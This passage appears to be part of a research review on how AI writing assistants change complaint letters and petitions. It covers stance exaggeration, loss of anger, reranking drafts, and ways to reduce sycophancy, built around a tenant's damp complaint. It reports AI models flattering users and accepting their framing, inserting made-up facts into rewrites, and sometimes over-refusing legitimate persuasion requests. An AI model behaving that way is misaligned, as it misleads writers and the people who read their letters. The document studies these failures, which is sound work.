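| Case ended at an early stage | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Case dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where the court gave a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins is far too uncertain to interpret, because only 47 of the cases with signs of AI reached a clear judgment. The difference in dismissals is statistically significant, but it does not show that AI harmed anyone's case. AI may bring in people with weak claims who would otherwise have given up, perhaps after a chatbot told them they were right. AI may also produce documents that look like legal arguments but don't contain any.

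Timing could also explain part of the gap. The figures for dismissals and early endings cover only finished cases, and a recent case is more likely to have finished if the court dismissed it quickly. The AI group probably contains a larger share of recent cases, since signs of AI became more common over time.

Cohen-Sasson points out that more people could still win in total. If 5 out of 100 plaintiffs succeed and AI brings in another 50 with equally good cases, the expected number of winners rises from 5 to 7.5. Some people may also value having their complaint heard even if they lose.

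Research on US consumer complaints is more encouraging. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), which tries to predict when financial companies compensate customers, cites work by Sang and Bae that combined real complaints with experiments. Sang and Bae found that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints, and they linked its wording to better results.

The two findings are compatible because the recipients have different jobs. A bank can decide that a refund costs less than arguing with a customer who writes well. A judge has to decide whether the law supports the claim, and extra citations don't help if it doesn't. The tenant's landlord is more like the bank at first, but becomes the defendant if the dispute goes to court. This explanation is a conjecture that neither group of complaints tests directly.

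Public bodies have also started to change how they handle what they receive. Governments had responded in just over half of the cases surveyed by Schmitz and colleagues, mostly with small measures such as guidance on using AI. In German and Japanese public consultations, officials dismissed responses in batches. Batch dismissal could hurt sincere objectors if an assistant has made their letters resemble everyone else's. In a quarter of all cases, governments introduced their own AI tools, usually for a single step such as analysing public comments. Software may increasingly process complaints before an official reads them.

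### One complaint in 36 styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy*, by Priest (2026), directly tests how the wording of a complaint changes the remedy, though with AI systems instead of people making the decisions. Two GPT models were given real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and told to rewrite them while preserving every fact. They rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, which imitated writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Two GPT models and a third system, Jev, then chose between no action, a remedy without money, and a payment.

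Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies. The differences were consistent but tiny. In the main test of 1,000 new complaints, no gap in payment rates exceeded half a percentage point. For GPT-4o-mini, the gaps by education and class came mainly from vocabulary, grammar and politeness.

Individual outcomes were less stable than those averages imply. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Most of this variation had causes other than discrimination against a type of writer. In Jev's scores, for example, it came mostly from accidental differences in phrasing, the choice of rewriting model, and the order of the options given to the system.

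Priest also had a model edit 200 of the complaints to add a documented bank error with a financial loss, or to recast the problem as the customer's own mistake. The three systems responded between 49 and 387 times as strongly to these changes in the facts as to changes in style. If human complaint handlers respond at all similarly, the polite version of the tenant's letter loses more by leaving out facts than it gains by being courteous.

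An assistant could still make the process fairer. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote all the complaints in one plain, polite style before deciding, its gap between education levels shrank by 94% and its gap between social classes by 87%, while its decisions remained just as sensitive to the facts. But the same rewriting reversed two of Jev's gaps, so a style that helps with one system may not help with another. The rewriting also did not make decisions about individual complaints more stable.

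Rewriting also risked changing the facts. Two other AI models checked a sample of the rewritten complaints against the originals for changes that could reasonably affect the remedy. One found such changes in 3.3% of rewrites and the other in 11.7%, even though the rewriting instruction was to keep every fact. The two rates differ too much for either to be precise. An ordinary request to "improve" a letter doesn't include that instruction, so the tenant would need to check that "since October" and "four times" are still there before sending it.

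## What an assistant owes an angry or one-sided writer

An assistant that keeps "since October" and "four times" in the tenant's letter has preserved the facts, but it still has to decide what to do with the anger and the accusations. That depends on its role. A scribe would leave the writer's position and feeling as they are. An advocate would make the best honest case, as a lawyer does. An adviser would raise the landlord's side and the likely consequences before drafting anything.

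Suppose another week passes without a repair. The tenant pastes a new draft into a chatbot and types "make this better":

> I have rung you a hundred times about the black wall in my son's room. You've known since October and you've done nothing. If it's not fixed by Friday I'm stopping the rent and going to the council. I hope your own kids end up sleeping in a room like this.

The real number of calls is still four.

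| In the draft | Scribe | Advocate | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exaggeration ("a hundred times") | Keeps it | Gives the dates of the four calls | Asks whether the tenant has a record of the calls |
| A justified accusation ("you've done nothing") | Keeps it | Puts it first, with the evidence | Asks whether the letting agent passed the messages on |
| A threat (the rent and the council) | Keeps both parts | Keeps the council and drops the rent | Explains the risks of stopping the rent |
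| A wish to hurt (the landlord's children) | Keeps it | Cuts it | Asks what the tenant hopes it will achieve |

### Scribe, advocate or adviser

The best argument for acting as a scribe is that the tenant will sign the letter and live with the results. The assistant has never seen the wall or heard the coughing, so it has no basis for deciding that the tenant is too angry. People also edit AI drafts very little, so any changes the assistant makes tend to stay in. And councillors can learn from letters how strongly people feel only if the letters express the writers' own feelings.

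But an assistant that stays faithful to a draft may still fail the person who wrote it. Someone who writes one formal letter a year may put "a hundred times" because they didn't think to list the dates. A landlord with a record of four calls could then dispute the number instead of discussing the damp. The rent is more serious, since a tenant in England who stops paying can give the landlord grounds for eviction. An assistant that notices this should tell the writer.

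The case for an assistant acting as an advocate starts from inequality. A letting agent has template letters and perhaps a solicitor, while the tenant has a phone and an hour in the evening. If the tenant could afford a lawyer, the lawyer would write a one-sided letter and nobody would object. But under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, lawyers may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person, or use means that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone. An assistant that followed those two rules would cut the hundred calls and the remark about the children, but keep the accusation.

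The comparison with lawyers is weaker when it comes to what the assistant knows and what checks it faces. A lawyer can question the client and read the lease, and can lose their licence for lying. The landlord can hire a lawyer too, and if the dispute goes to court, a judge hears both sides. A chatbot usually has only one person's account, and someone who reads a petition may never hear from the other side. Without those checks, an assistant acting as an advocate can easily allege "wilful neglect" and state a diagnosis that no doctor has made. It may also mislead the person it is writing for. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, it was one-sided facts that hardened people's opinions, and an advocate's job is to supply them.

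The adviser treats the letter only as a means to what the tenant wants, which is a dry wall and a healthy child. Lawyers have this duty too, since the same American rules require them to give candid advice. The best time to give that advice is before the writer has a fluent draft to accept. Some of the Claude users who sent messages and regretted them almost immediately might have been grateful if Claude had asked them a question first.

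However, the tenant asked for a letter and has waited for months. If asked to consider the landlord's difficulties, the tenant could feel ignored again. The adviser also knows no more of the story than the advocate does, and may be wrong. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who read a disapproving reply were less sure they were right than people who read an approving one. Doubt is useful to someone who has behaved badly, but it could lead a tenant with a good case to drop it.

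No single role handles the whole draft well. The advocate is right to replace "a hundred times" with the four dates of the phone calls, which are more accurate and harder to dismiss, as long as the assistant tells the tenant about the change. The adviser is right about the rent, because the tenant could lose the flat and may not know it. The accusation should stay, unless the tenant has reason to think the messages never arrived. The wish to hurt is harder to handle, because the assistant can't use phone records or housing law to decide whether anger belongs in the letter at all.

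### Whether anger belongs in the letter

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that ordinary anger contains a mistake. Following Aristotle, she thinks it combines a belief that someone has wrongfully damaged something one cares about with a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer in return. The belief may well be true, but the wish is mistaken in one of two ways. The angry person may imagine that payback will repair the damage, which Nussbaum calls magical thinking. For example, harm to a landlord's children will not stop a tenant's son coughing. Or the person may feel humiliated and want to bring the offender down. That can work, but it treats relative status as more important than it is.

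Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls Transition-Anger, the thought that something is outrageous and somebody should do something about it. A person who feels it looks ahead to a remedy and doesn't want anyone to suffer.

Amia Srinivasan, in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), objects that critics of anger tend to ask only whether it does any good, which is a separate question from whether it fits the facts. Anger is apt if it is a proportionate response to a real wrong, even when it makes the angry person's situation worse. Srinivasan compares apt anger to appreciating something beautiful, which is worth doing whether or not anything comes of it. She also denies that anger must involve a desire for revenge, since an angry person may only want the wrongdoer to recognise what they did.

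Srinivasan argues that victims who must stay calm to get a hearing suffer a second wrong, which she calls affective injustice. They have to choose between responding to the first wrong as it deserves and protecting their own interests. She thinks they lose something by giving up their anger even when doing so is sensible, though she doesn't claim that they should always choose anger.

Myisha Cherry's *The Case for Rage* (2021), a book about the struggle against racism, defends anger as useful as well as apt. Cherry distinguishes kinds of rage by their targets and aims, the actions they motivate and the outlook behind them. She rejects the kind that seeks to eliminate other people. The kind she defends, named after the poet Audre Lorde, is directed at those complicit in racism and seeks change. She argues that it gives people the energy to act. A dispute over damp is different, but asking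 who an angry sentence is aimed at and what it is for is a good way to edit a complaint.

Research on protest gives Cherry's claim about motivation some support. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 effects measured in earlier research on why people protest. People with a sense of injustice were more willing to act, and feelings such as anger predicted action better than an unemotional judgement that something was unfair. In *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (2011), Tausch and colleagues studied German students who opposed tuition fees, and Muslims in India and Britain. Anger was linked mainly to conventional protest, such as demonstrations, while contempt was linked to more extreme tactics. One explanation is that angry people still expect the other side to change, while contemptuous people no longer do.

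Much of this evidence is correlational, and it concerns how people felt, not the wording of the petitions they signed. It suggests but doesn't show that an assistant could weaken a petition by removing the anger.

None of these arguments supports removing all the anger from the tenant's letter. Even Nussbaum's supports removing only the last sentence of the new draft, which Srinivasan and Cherry presumably wouldn't defend either, because the landlord's children have done nothing wrong. But the polite version of the tenant's first letter, which began "I am writing to raise a concern", also loses the outrage that Nussbaum accepts. The first letter also said "You people don't care who gets ill as long as the rent comes in", which is a harder case. If that is true, the anger in it is apt. But "you people" sounds more like contempt, and the tenant has no evidence of what the landlord cares about.

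### Tone policing and the case for calm

Activists call it "tone policing" when someone responds to how a complaint is made instead of what it is about. In her 1981 speech *The Uses of Anger*, Lorde recalled speaking angrily at an academic conference, where a white woman asked her to say how she felt but added "don't say it too harshly or I cannot hear you". An assistant that makes letters less angry by default, as those in the British experiment did, polices the tenant's tone on the landlord's behalf before the landlord has seen the letter. The tenant may not realise that they could have kept the letter angry.

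The usual reply, that calm letters get better results, is plausible for some recipients, but the evidence is mixed. Polite rewrites did better in Nguyen and colleagues' study of workplace emails, but style mattered far less than the facts in Priest's test of consumer complaints. AI systems did the judging in both studies.

Experiments suggest that anger sometimes helps in negotiation. In Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead's *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* (2004), people bargaining by computer over the sale of mobile phones conceded more to a buyer who expressed anger than to one who seemed happy. But in *Expressing Anger in Conflict* (2007), Van Kleef and Côté found that negotiators in a strong position took a harder line when they thought the other side's anger was out of place. A landlord is usually in a stronger position than a tenant, so a calm letter from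 the tenant may well work better. A petition is different because its readers are potential allies, and it may need to make them angry too.

Even where calm works better, this is a reason for the assistant to tell the tenant so, not to make the decision for them. It could offer a calmer wording beside the original, as in the experiment on gun-control arguments. It could also keep the anger and aim it better. After asking for the dates of the calls, it might return this:

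> The wall in my son's bedroom has been black since October. I rang you on 14 October, 2 November, 20 November and 1 December, and nobody came. He coughs all night. It is disgraceful to leave a child sleeping in that room. Fix it by Friday or I will report you to the council.

In a short note, the assistant could explain that it replaced "a hundred times" with the dates and removed the remark about the landlord's children, and that stopping the rent could put the tenant's home at risk. The tenant could still put any of it back.

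### What developers tell their models to do

The main AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and these rules contain parts of all three roles. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), a model asked to transform a text, for instance by translating or reformatting it, should change nothing else, though in a chat it may point out that other changes are needed. In one of its examples, a programmer wants type labels added to code that also contains a bug. The model should add the labels, leave the bug alone and mention it afterwards.

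This is the scribe's rule plus a little advice. If the tenant asked only for corrected spelling, the assistant should leave "a hundred times" unchanged and perhaps add a comment. A request to "make this better" is less clear, because the tenant hasn't said what the assistant may change.

OpenAI's rules for writing arguments on request are closer to the advocate's role. The models should give balanced answers to contested questions by default, but generally argue for any position when asked. If a user wants a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys, the model should make that case. In OpenAI's example of a bad response, the model refuses and describes the drawbacks instead.

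OpenAI's rule about users whose requests may conflict with their long-term goals has the assistant act as an adviser. In the example, someone who is "SO OVER" their job plans to quit the next day and wants a professional resignation letter that makes it clear they are tired of missing out on promotions. The response OpenAI prefers mentions that the user is saving for a home, warns that quitting without another income could delay buying one, and suggests alternatives, but it doesn't include a letter. OpenAI labels a polite, grateful letter a violation.

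The rule is to note the concern briefly and then respect the user's decision, but the example goes further. The example also relies on the user having mentioned the savings before. With a stranger's complaint, any claim about the writer's long-term goals would be a guess.

OpenAI gives the adviser's rule less authority than the other two. It is a guideline, so context alone can override it, but only an explicit instruction can override the rules on transforming text and arguing a position. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant is therefore closest to a scribe when editing and to an advocate when drafting, and it occasionally gives advice.

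The rules on honesty and abuse are also closer to a scribe's. By default, the models should not mislead third parties, such as the landlord, or gratuitously abuse individuals. But a user can override both defaults with an explicit instruction, unless a stricter rule applies, such as the ban on helping with illicit behaviour. A tenant who insisted could apparently keep the remark about the landlord's children, whereas a lawyer bound by the American rules would have to refuse to include it.

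OpenAI applies a stricter rule to political advocacy, which users cannot override. Its models must not produce content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups, but they may help with persuasion aimed at a broad audience. A petition about damp addressed to the whole town is therefore acceptable, but a letter to one councillor is less clearly so. OpenAI forbids a request for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, which is plainly manipulative. It also forbids a request for a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, which uses no obvious trick beyond choosing an audience. Advocates routinely tailor their arguments to their reader, and a cautious model might refuse to help with that.

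OpenAI's style rules may also contribute to the loss of anger. By default, its models should sound professional, avoid hyperbole and be "generally hopeful and positive". These rules mostly cover what the assistant says in its own voice, and the user's tone can override the professional default, but a model could easily write a user's letter in the same style. This would fit the calmer, more hopeful impression that AI-assisted writers made on British readers. The rules can't be the whole explanation, because that experiment also used Claude and DeepSeek, which they don't cover.

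To avoid sycophancy, OpenAI wants its models to act as a "firm sounding board" and not to change their account of the facts to suit the user. A tenant who asks "Am I being unreasonable?" should get the same facts as a landlord who asks whether the tenant is being unreasonable.

Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. This principle comes from Claude's constitution, a public statement of the values the company wants Claude to have. It requires Claude to treat users fairly, but it doesn't require every text to be balanced. Claude could satisfy it by writing equally strong petitions for the tenants and the landlords. A model that thought fairness required balance within each text would temper both petitions.

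Anthropic's January 2026 constitution applies its honesty rules to Claude's own sincere assertions, so persuasive writing a user requests doesn't count as lying. When Claude helps someone negotiate, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent their interests, much like a lawyer. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid flattery and consider users' deeper goals and wellbeing, while respecting their right to decide for themselves. Claude therefore acts as both advocate and adviser, and has to judge when advice is welcome.

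Models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI acknowledges that its products do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using other models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation and on the rule against giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice. OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions, so on this evidence they were more reliable at arguing a case than at refraining when they should.

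According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company has since removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The update matters for complaints because the assistant often has only the writer's word. If a model treats every claim it can't verify as unsupported, it will question the tenant about the phone calls before writing anything, even when the tenant only wanted the complaint written down.

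## Which changes to assistants have been shown to work

Telling an assistant to preserve the writer's position did little in Röttger and colleagues' third study, which had 769 writers and 2,543 readers. They added 113 words to the model's instructions, telling it that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should preserve the writer's stance. With ordinary instructions, the AI paragraphs seemed 7.4 points more extreme than the writers' own. With the added words, the gap was 6.2 points, a reduction that could be due to chance.

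Another method, reranking, reduced it to 3.4 points. The models could evidently write more faithful paragraphs, but a separate step had to select them.

### Choosing among ten drafts

In reranking, the assistant writes several drafts and a separate program chooses the one that best matches the writer's stance. The researchers trained two predictors for this, starting from GPT-4.1 and using the ratings from their main experiment. One estimates where readers will place the stance of a paragraph's author between 0 and 100. The other sets the target by estimating, from the writer's bullet points alone, where readers would place a paragraph the writer wrote unaided.

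When a writer submitted bullet points, the assistant produced ten drafts. The program then compared each draft's distance from the midpoint with the target's:

δ = |predicted stance of the draft − 50| − |target − 50|

A positive δ means the draft is more extreme than the writer's own paragraph would be, and a negative δ means it is milder. The program multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 for more extreme drafts and by 0.448 for the others, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. It then chose the draft with the lowest penalty.

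Suppose the target for a supporter of the damp petition is 68, which is 18 points from the midpoint. The table shows invented predictions for three of the ten drafts.

| Draft | Predicted stance | Distance from midpoint | δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | +12 | 8.3 |
| B | 72 | 22 | +4 | 2.8 |
| C | 62 | 12 | −6 | 2.7 |

Draft C narrowly wins, although B is closer to the target, because the penalty for exaggeration is heavier.

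The formula compares only distances from the midpoint, so it doesn't detect when a draft changes sides. A draft at 32, which opposes the petition as firmly as the writer supports it, would have a δ of 0 and score better than all three. An assistant that has the writer's reasons should rarely change sides, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that some models often did so when drafting from a single sentence. A public version would need to check the side as well as the distance.

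The predictions are also rough. On paragraphs outside the training data, the estimates of the target were off by an average of 9.3 points, more than the 7.4-point distortion the program was correcting. So although reranking works on average across writers, it could easily be wrong about a particular letter.

Reranking also made the assistant less popular. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 58.9% of cases without reranking and 48.8% with it. This is probably because the chosen drafts had lost some of the qualities writers wanted. AI's usual boosts to confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27%, and its boost to how knowledgeable the writer seemed shrank by 17%.

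These losses arise because readers who found a writer extreme also tended to find the writer confident (a correlation of 0.60), clear (0.52) and knowledgeable (0.28). The more closely a quality was linked to extremity, the more reranking reduced it. For example, "Landlords must repair damp within two weeks" is firmer, more confident and clearer than "Landlords should probably try to repair damp within about two weeks", so a program that picks the milder sentence reduces all three qualities.

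This trade-off may be avoidable, though. The program scored drafts only on stance, and one that also scored clarity might find a draft that is clear without being more extreme. The same method could target the loss of anger, which may matter more to someone with a complaint. Röttger and colleagues say it can be aimed at other distortions, but they tested it only on extremity. They also warn that developers have little reason to adopt a fix that makes people like the product less.

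### Making chatbots less agreeable

Reranking corrects a text, but a chatbot may harden the writer's opinion before any text is written. Researchers have tested several ways to reduce sycophancy on questions or requests for advice, but none on writing tasks.

The easiest change is telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute." Cheng's team found that this makes the model more critical, according to Stanford's announcement, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), which does not give the size of the effect.

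Turning the user's statement into a question is a more thoroughly tested remedy. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They reworded each question as ten statements, such as "I believe that…" and "I am convinced that…". The questions and statements together made 440 prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every prompt ten times, and two models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

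Users' questions produced almost no sycophancy, but their statements produced more, especially when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person. The researchers then tried to reduce sycophancy in response to statements. The estimates below come from their statistical model, and lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

| How the model handled a statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Answered it | 1.13 |
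| Answered it under an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Turned it into a question, then answered that | 0.16 |
| Answered a question that another model had made from it | −0.55 |

Anyone can use this method without waiting for a developer. Instead of typing "I'm convinced my landlord is to blame", the tenant could ask "Is a landlord responsible for damp in a rented flat?" But the test may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because a bare question contains no opinion to agree with, so some kinds of sycophancy can hardly occur in the answer. Most answers in the study also scored low, with a median of 1 out of 15. The method is more useful in the conversation before a complaint letter than in drafting it, because a request for a draft is not a claim that can be reworded as a question. Dubois and colleagues caution that automatic rewording could subtly change what a user meant.

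Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, also found that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. Having the models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked much better, bringing sycophancy close to zero while the models still responded to real evidence. In the tenant's case, the model would work out what it would say to someone who thought the landlord was blameless, and then check whether its answer to the tenant depended on anything besides the tenant's opinion.

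Plain instructions may fall short because sycophancy has several parts that do not change together. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates validation (affirming the user's feelings or perspective) from framing (accepting the user's assumptions without question). On general requests for advice, GPT-4o validated users 56 percentage points more often than human advisers did and accepted their framing 34 points more often. When the researchers told it to do less of both when appropriate, its validation rose to 71 points above the advisers' rate, while it overcorrected on framing, accepting users' assumptions 58 points less often than the advisers did.

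Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives brought its acceptance of users' framing to 9 points below the human rate, although someone in distress may not want two opposing answers. Extra training lowered a small Llama model's validation rate from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below, but similar training aimed at framing had almost no effect. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split the training reward into five parts, including resistance to pressure and factual correctness. This reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points on a standard test.

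Framing matters more than validation for advocacy writing because one-sided facts harden opinions more, as Rathje and colleagues found. If a chatbot stops saying "you're right to be upset" but still writes as if the landlord ignored the calls on purpose, the more harmful problem remains. The chatbot may also lose users, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more eager to return to the approving chatbot.

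### Calming the conversation

An assistant can try to de-escalate instead of challenging the user. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) describes an assistant given standing instructions based on nonviolent communication, a method of resolving conflict that separates observations from judgements. The instructions required it to stick to observable facts, acknowledge feelings without endorsing blame, avoid guessing at motives, and ask questions before giving advice when important details were missing.

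The researchers tested the instructions on three small models, each talking to three simulated users who differed in how willing they were to calm down. Each pairing had 500 disputes of five turns each, and another model judged whether the user ended up more or less hostile. With the most stubborn user, the share of conversations that escalated fell from 64.4% to 56.4% for a Llama model, from 70.0% to 62.0% for Qwen, and from 83.8% to 76.4% for Mistral. With the other users, it fell by 0.8 to 6 percentage points.

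These improvements are modest, and no people took part. The score also counts a calmer user as a success, even if the user had good reason to be angry. Some of the rules would be a poor fit for a complaint, because the assistant must not frame anyone as right or wrong and must never encourage "calling out" others, which is the purpose of many petitions. An assistant that followed these rules while drafting would probably remove the tenant's justified accusation along with the insults.

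The remedies can also work against each other. In one of the successful conversations, the assistant began with "I hear how frustrated you are", which *ELEPHANT* could well count as validation. A developer who trained a model to avoid such sentences might lose some of the calming effect. An assistant would do better to acknowledge the tenant's anger while questioning the tenant's assumptions.

### Giving the writer more to do

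Some remedies change how people use an assistant instead of changing the model. The best supported is writing a draft first, since distortion in the main British experiment was about half as large when the model had a full paragraph to work from.

Other studies in which people started without AI have measured their sense of ownership, not the position in the text. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who came up with ideas alone before using a model gave themselves more credit than those who used it from the start (an average rating of 4.3 against 3.4) and gave the model less (4.2 against 5.4). In *PeerPen* (2026), people writing supportive messages with an AI tool felt most like authors when they wrote first and then revised with it. Two of them said that they would have drawn on their own experiences, while the tool could offer only general statements. A tenant who writes their own account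 of the problem before using an assistant gives it specific details to preserve in the complaint.

Writing first also helps writers keep to their own plan. One trained writer who had meant to start with an overview told Bhat and colleagues that the assistant's inline suggestions "jumped right into examples".

Asking writers for more input has weaker support. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that getting people to write longer prompts can make them feel more ownership of the text, but *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) notes that longer prompts restore only part of the ownership that writers lose to AI. More ownership could be useful if, as Corpus and colleagues suspect, people do less to promote petitions they did not really write. But it does not make the text accurate, and writers who feel more ownership may check the text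 less carefully.

The kind of input probably matters more than the amount, since bullet points alone led to more exaggeration than a rating alone. The British experiment did not test asking writers for both, which is the obvious solution.

Assistants can also show writers what has changed. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) introduced InkSync, an editor that marks each suggested insertion and deletion in the document and lets the writer accept or dismiss it. The underlying model, GPT-4, also labels edits that add information the writer did not supply. A model can usually detect that a claim is new even when it can't determine whether the claim is true. In a sample of 200 edits, GPT-4's labels matched a person's 97.5% of the time.

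The researchers tested the labels with 35 people who were customising emails for an invented travel agency. They made the system suggest false information in about half of its edits. Without warnings, participants rejected 23.4% of the false edits. When the editor showed warnings about new information and offered web searches to check it, they rejected 43.5%, but still accepted more than half. A typical check took 44 seconds. Participants used the version without warnings first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

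Even so, this result is better than those of general disclaimers about AI, which changed neither what the British writers accepted nor what the American autocomplete users came to believe. An InkSync warning points to a particular claim that the writer can check. The tenant could check a claim about their own phone calls even faster than a traveller could look up a hotel. However, InkSync warns only about additions, so if an edit deleted "since October", the editor would show the deletion without a warning.

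### A damp complaint from draft to score

The following example combines several of these remedies. The letters and scores are invented, and none of the studies above tested the whole procedure.

Friday passes without a repair, and the tenant drafts a complaint to the council:

> My landlord is poisoning my son. The wall in his room has been black since October. I've rung four times and nobody has come. He's been to the doctor twice with his chest. The whole building is rotten. These people should be locked up. I want someone to do something.

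The assistant first asks what the tenant wants and who will read the letter. The tenant wants an inspection and a repair, and the reader will be a housing officer who knows nothing about the case. The assistant also asks how much the landlord is to blame, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (entirely), and the tenant says 90. It then sorts the draft into facts, feelings and demands.

| In the draft | Kind | What the assistant does |
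|---|---|---|
| The date, the four calls and the two visits to the doctor | Facts the tenant can support | Keeps them |
| "Poisoning my son" | Anger mixed with a claim about the cause | Asks what the doctor said |
| "The whole building is rotten" | A claim without support | Asks which other flats have damp |
| "Should be locked up" | Anger | Offers a choice of tone |
| "I want someone to do something" | A vague demand | Replaces it with the inspection and repair |

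The tenant replies that the doctor thought damp could be making the boy's chest worse, and that the flat below has damp too. The assistant offers a choice between "I am furious that he has to live like this" and "He should not have to live like this", and the tenant chooses the first, angrier version.

> My landlord has left my son sleeping beside a black, damp wall since October. I have rung four times and nobody has come. My son has been to the doctor twice with his chest, and the doctor said damp could be making it worse. The flat below has damp too. I am furious that he has to live like this. Please inspect the flat and make the landlord repair it.

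The assistant marks every change, so the tenant can see that it removed the word "poisoning" and can restore it. It asks only about points that affect the letter, because someone who has already waited for months would give up on a long questionnaire.

For comparison, suppose the tenant had simply typed "make this better" and received this:

> I am writing to report damp in my rented flat, which may be affecting my son's health. My landlord has not yet arranged a repair, despite several written requests. The flat may also breach fire regulations. I would be grateful for your advice.

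To score the letters, a researcher could give each version to ten readers who do not know where it came from. The readers would rate how much the writer blames the landlord, on the same scale the tenant used, and how angry the writer seems, also from 0 to 100. Someone else would split each letter into factual claims and check them against the draft and the tenant's answers.

| | Tenant's draft | "Make this better" | Letter from the procedure |
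|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 88 | 66 | 86 |
| Stance shift | – | −22 | −2 |
| Anger | 85 | 20 | 60 |
| Change in anger | – | −65 | −25 |
| Claims added | – | 2 | 2 |
| Added claims that came from the tenant | – | 0 | 2 |
| Supported facts lost | – | 3 | 0 |

Both letters add two claims, so counting the additions would not distinguish them. The written requests and the fire regulations in the quick rewrite are made up, while the doctor's opinion and the neighbour's damp in the other letter came from the tenant. The quick rewrite also drops the date, the number of calls and the visits to the doctor.

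The stance scores are best compared with the tenant's own answer of 90, because the draft may have understated what the tenant believes. The 25-point drop in anger is a fault only if the tenant did not want it. Here the tenant saw the choices and picked the angrier sentence, whereas the quick rewrite removed nearly all the anger without giving the tenant a choice.

Ten readers are enough to detect only large changes. If readers' ratings of the same letter have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two averages of ten has a standard error of about 9. A shift of −22 points would then probably be real, but one of −2 could easily be chance. A researcher would need to score at least 40 letters this way to reliably detect an average shift of 4 points. That is about the size of the effect on extremity in the main British experiment.
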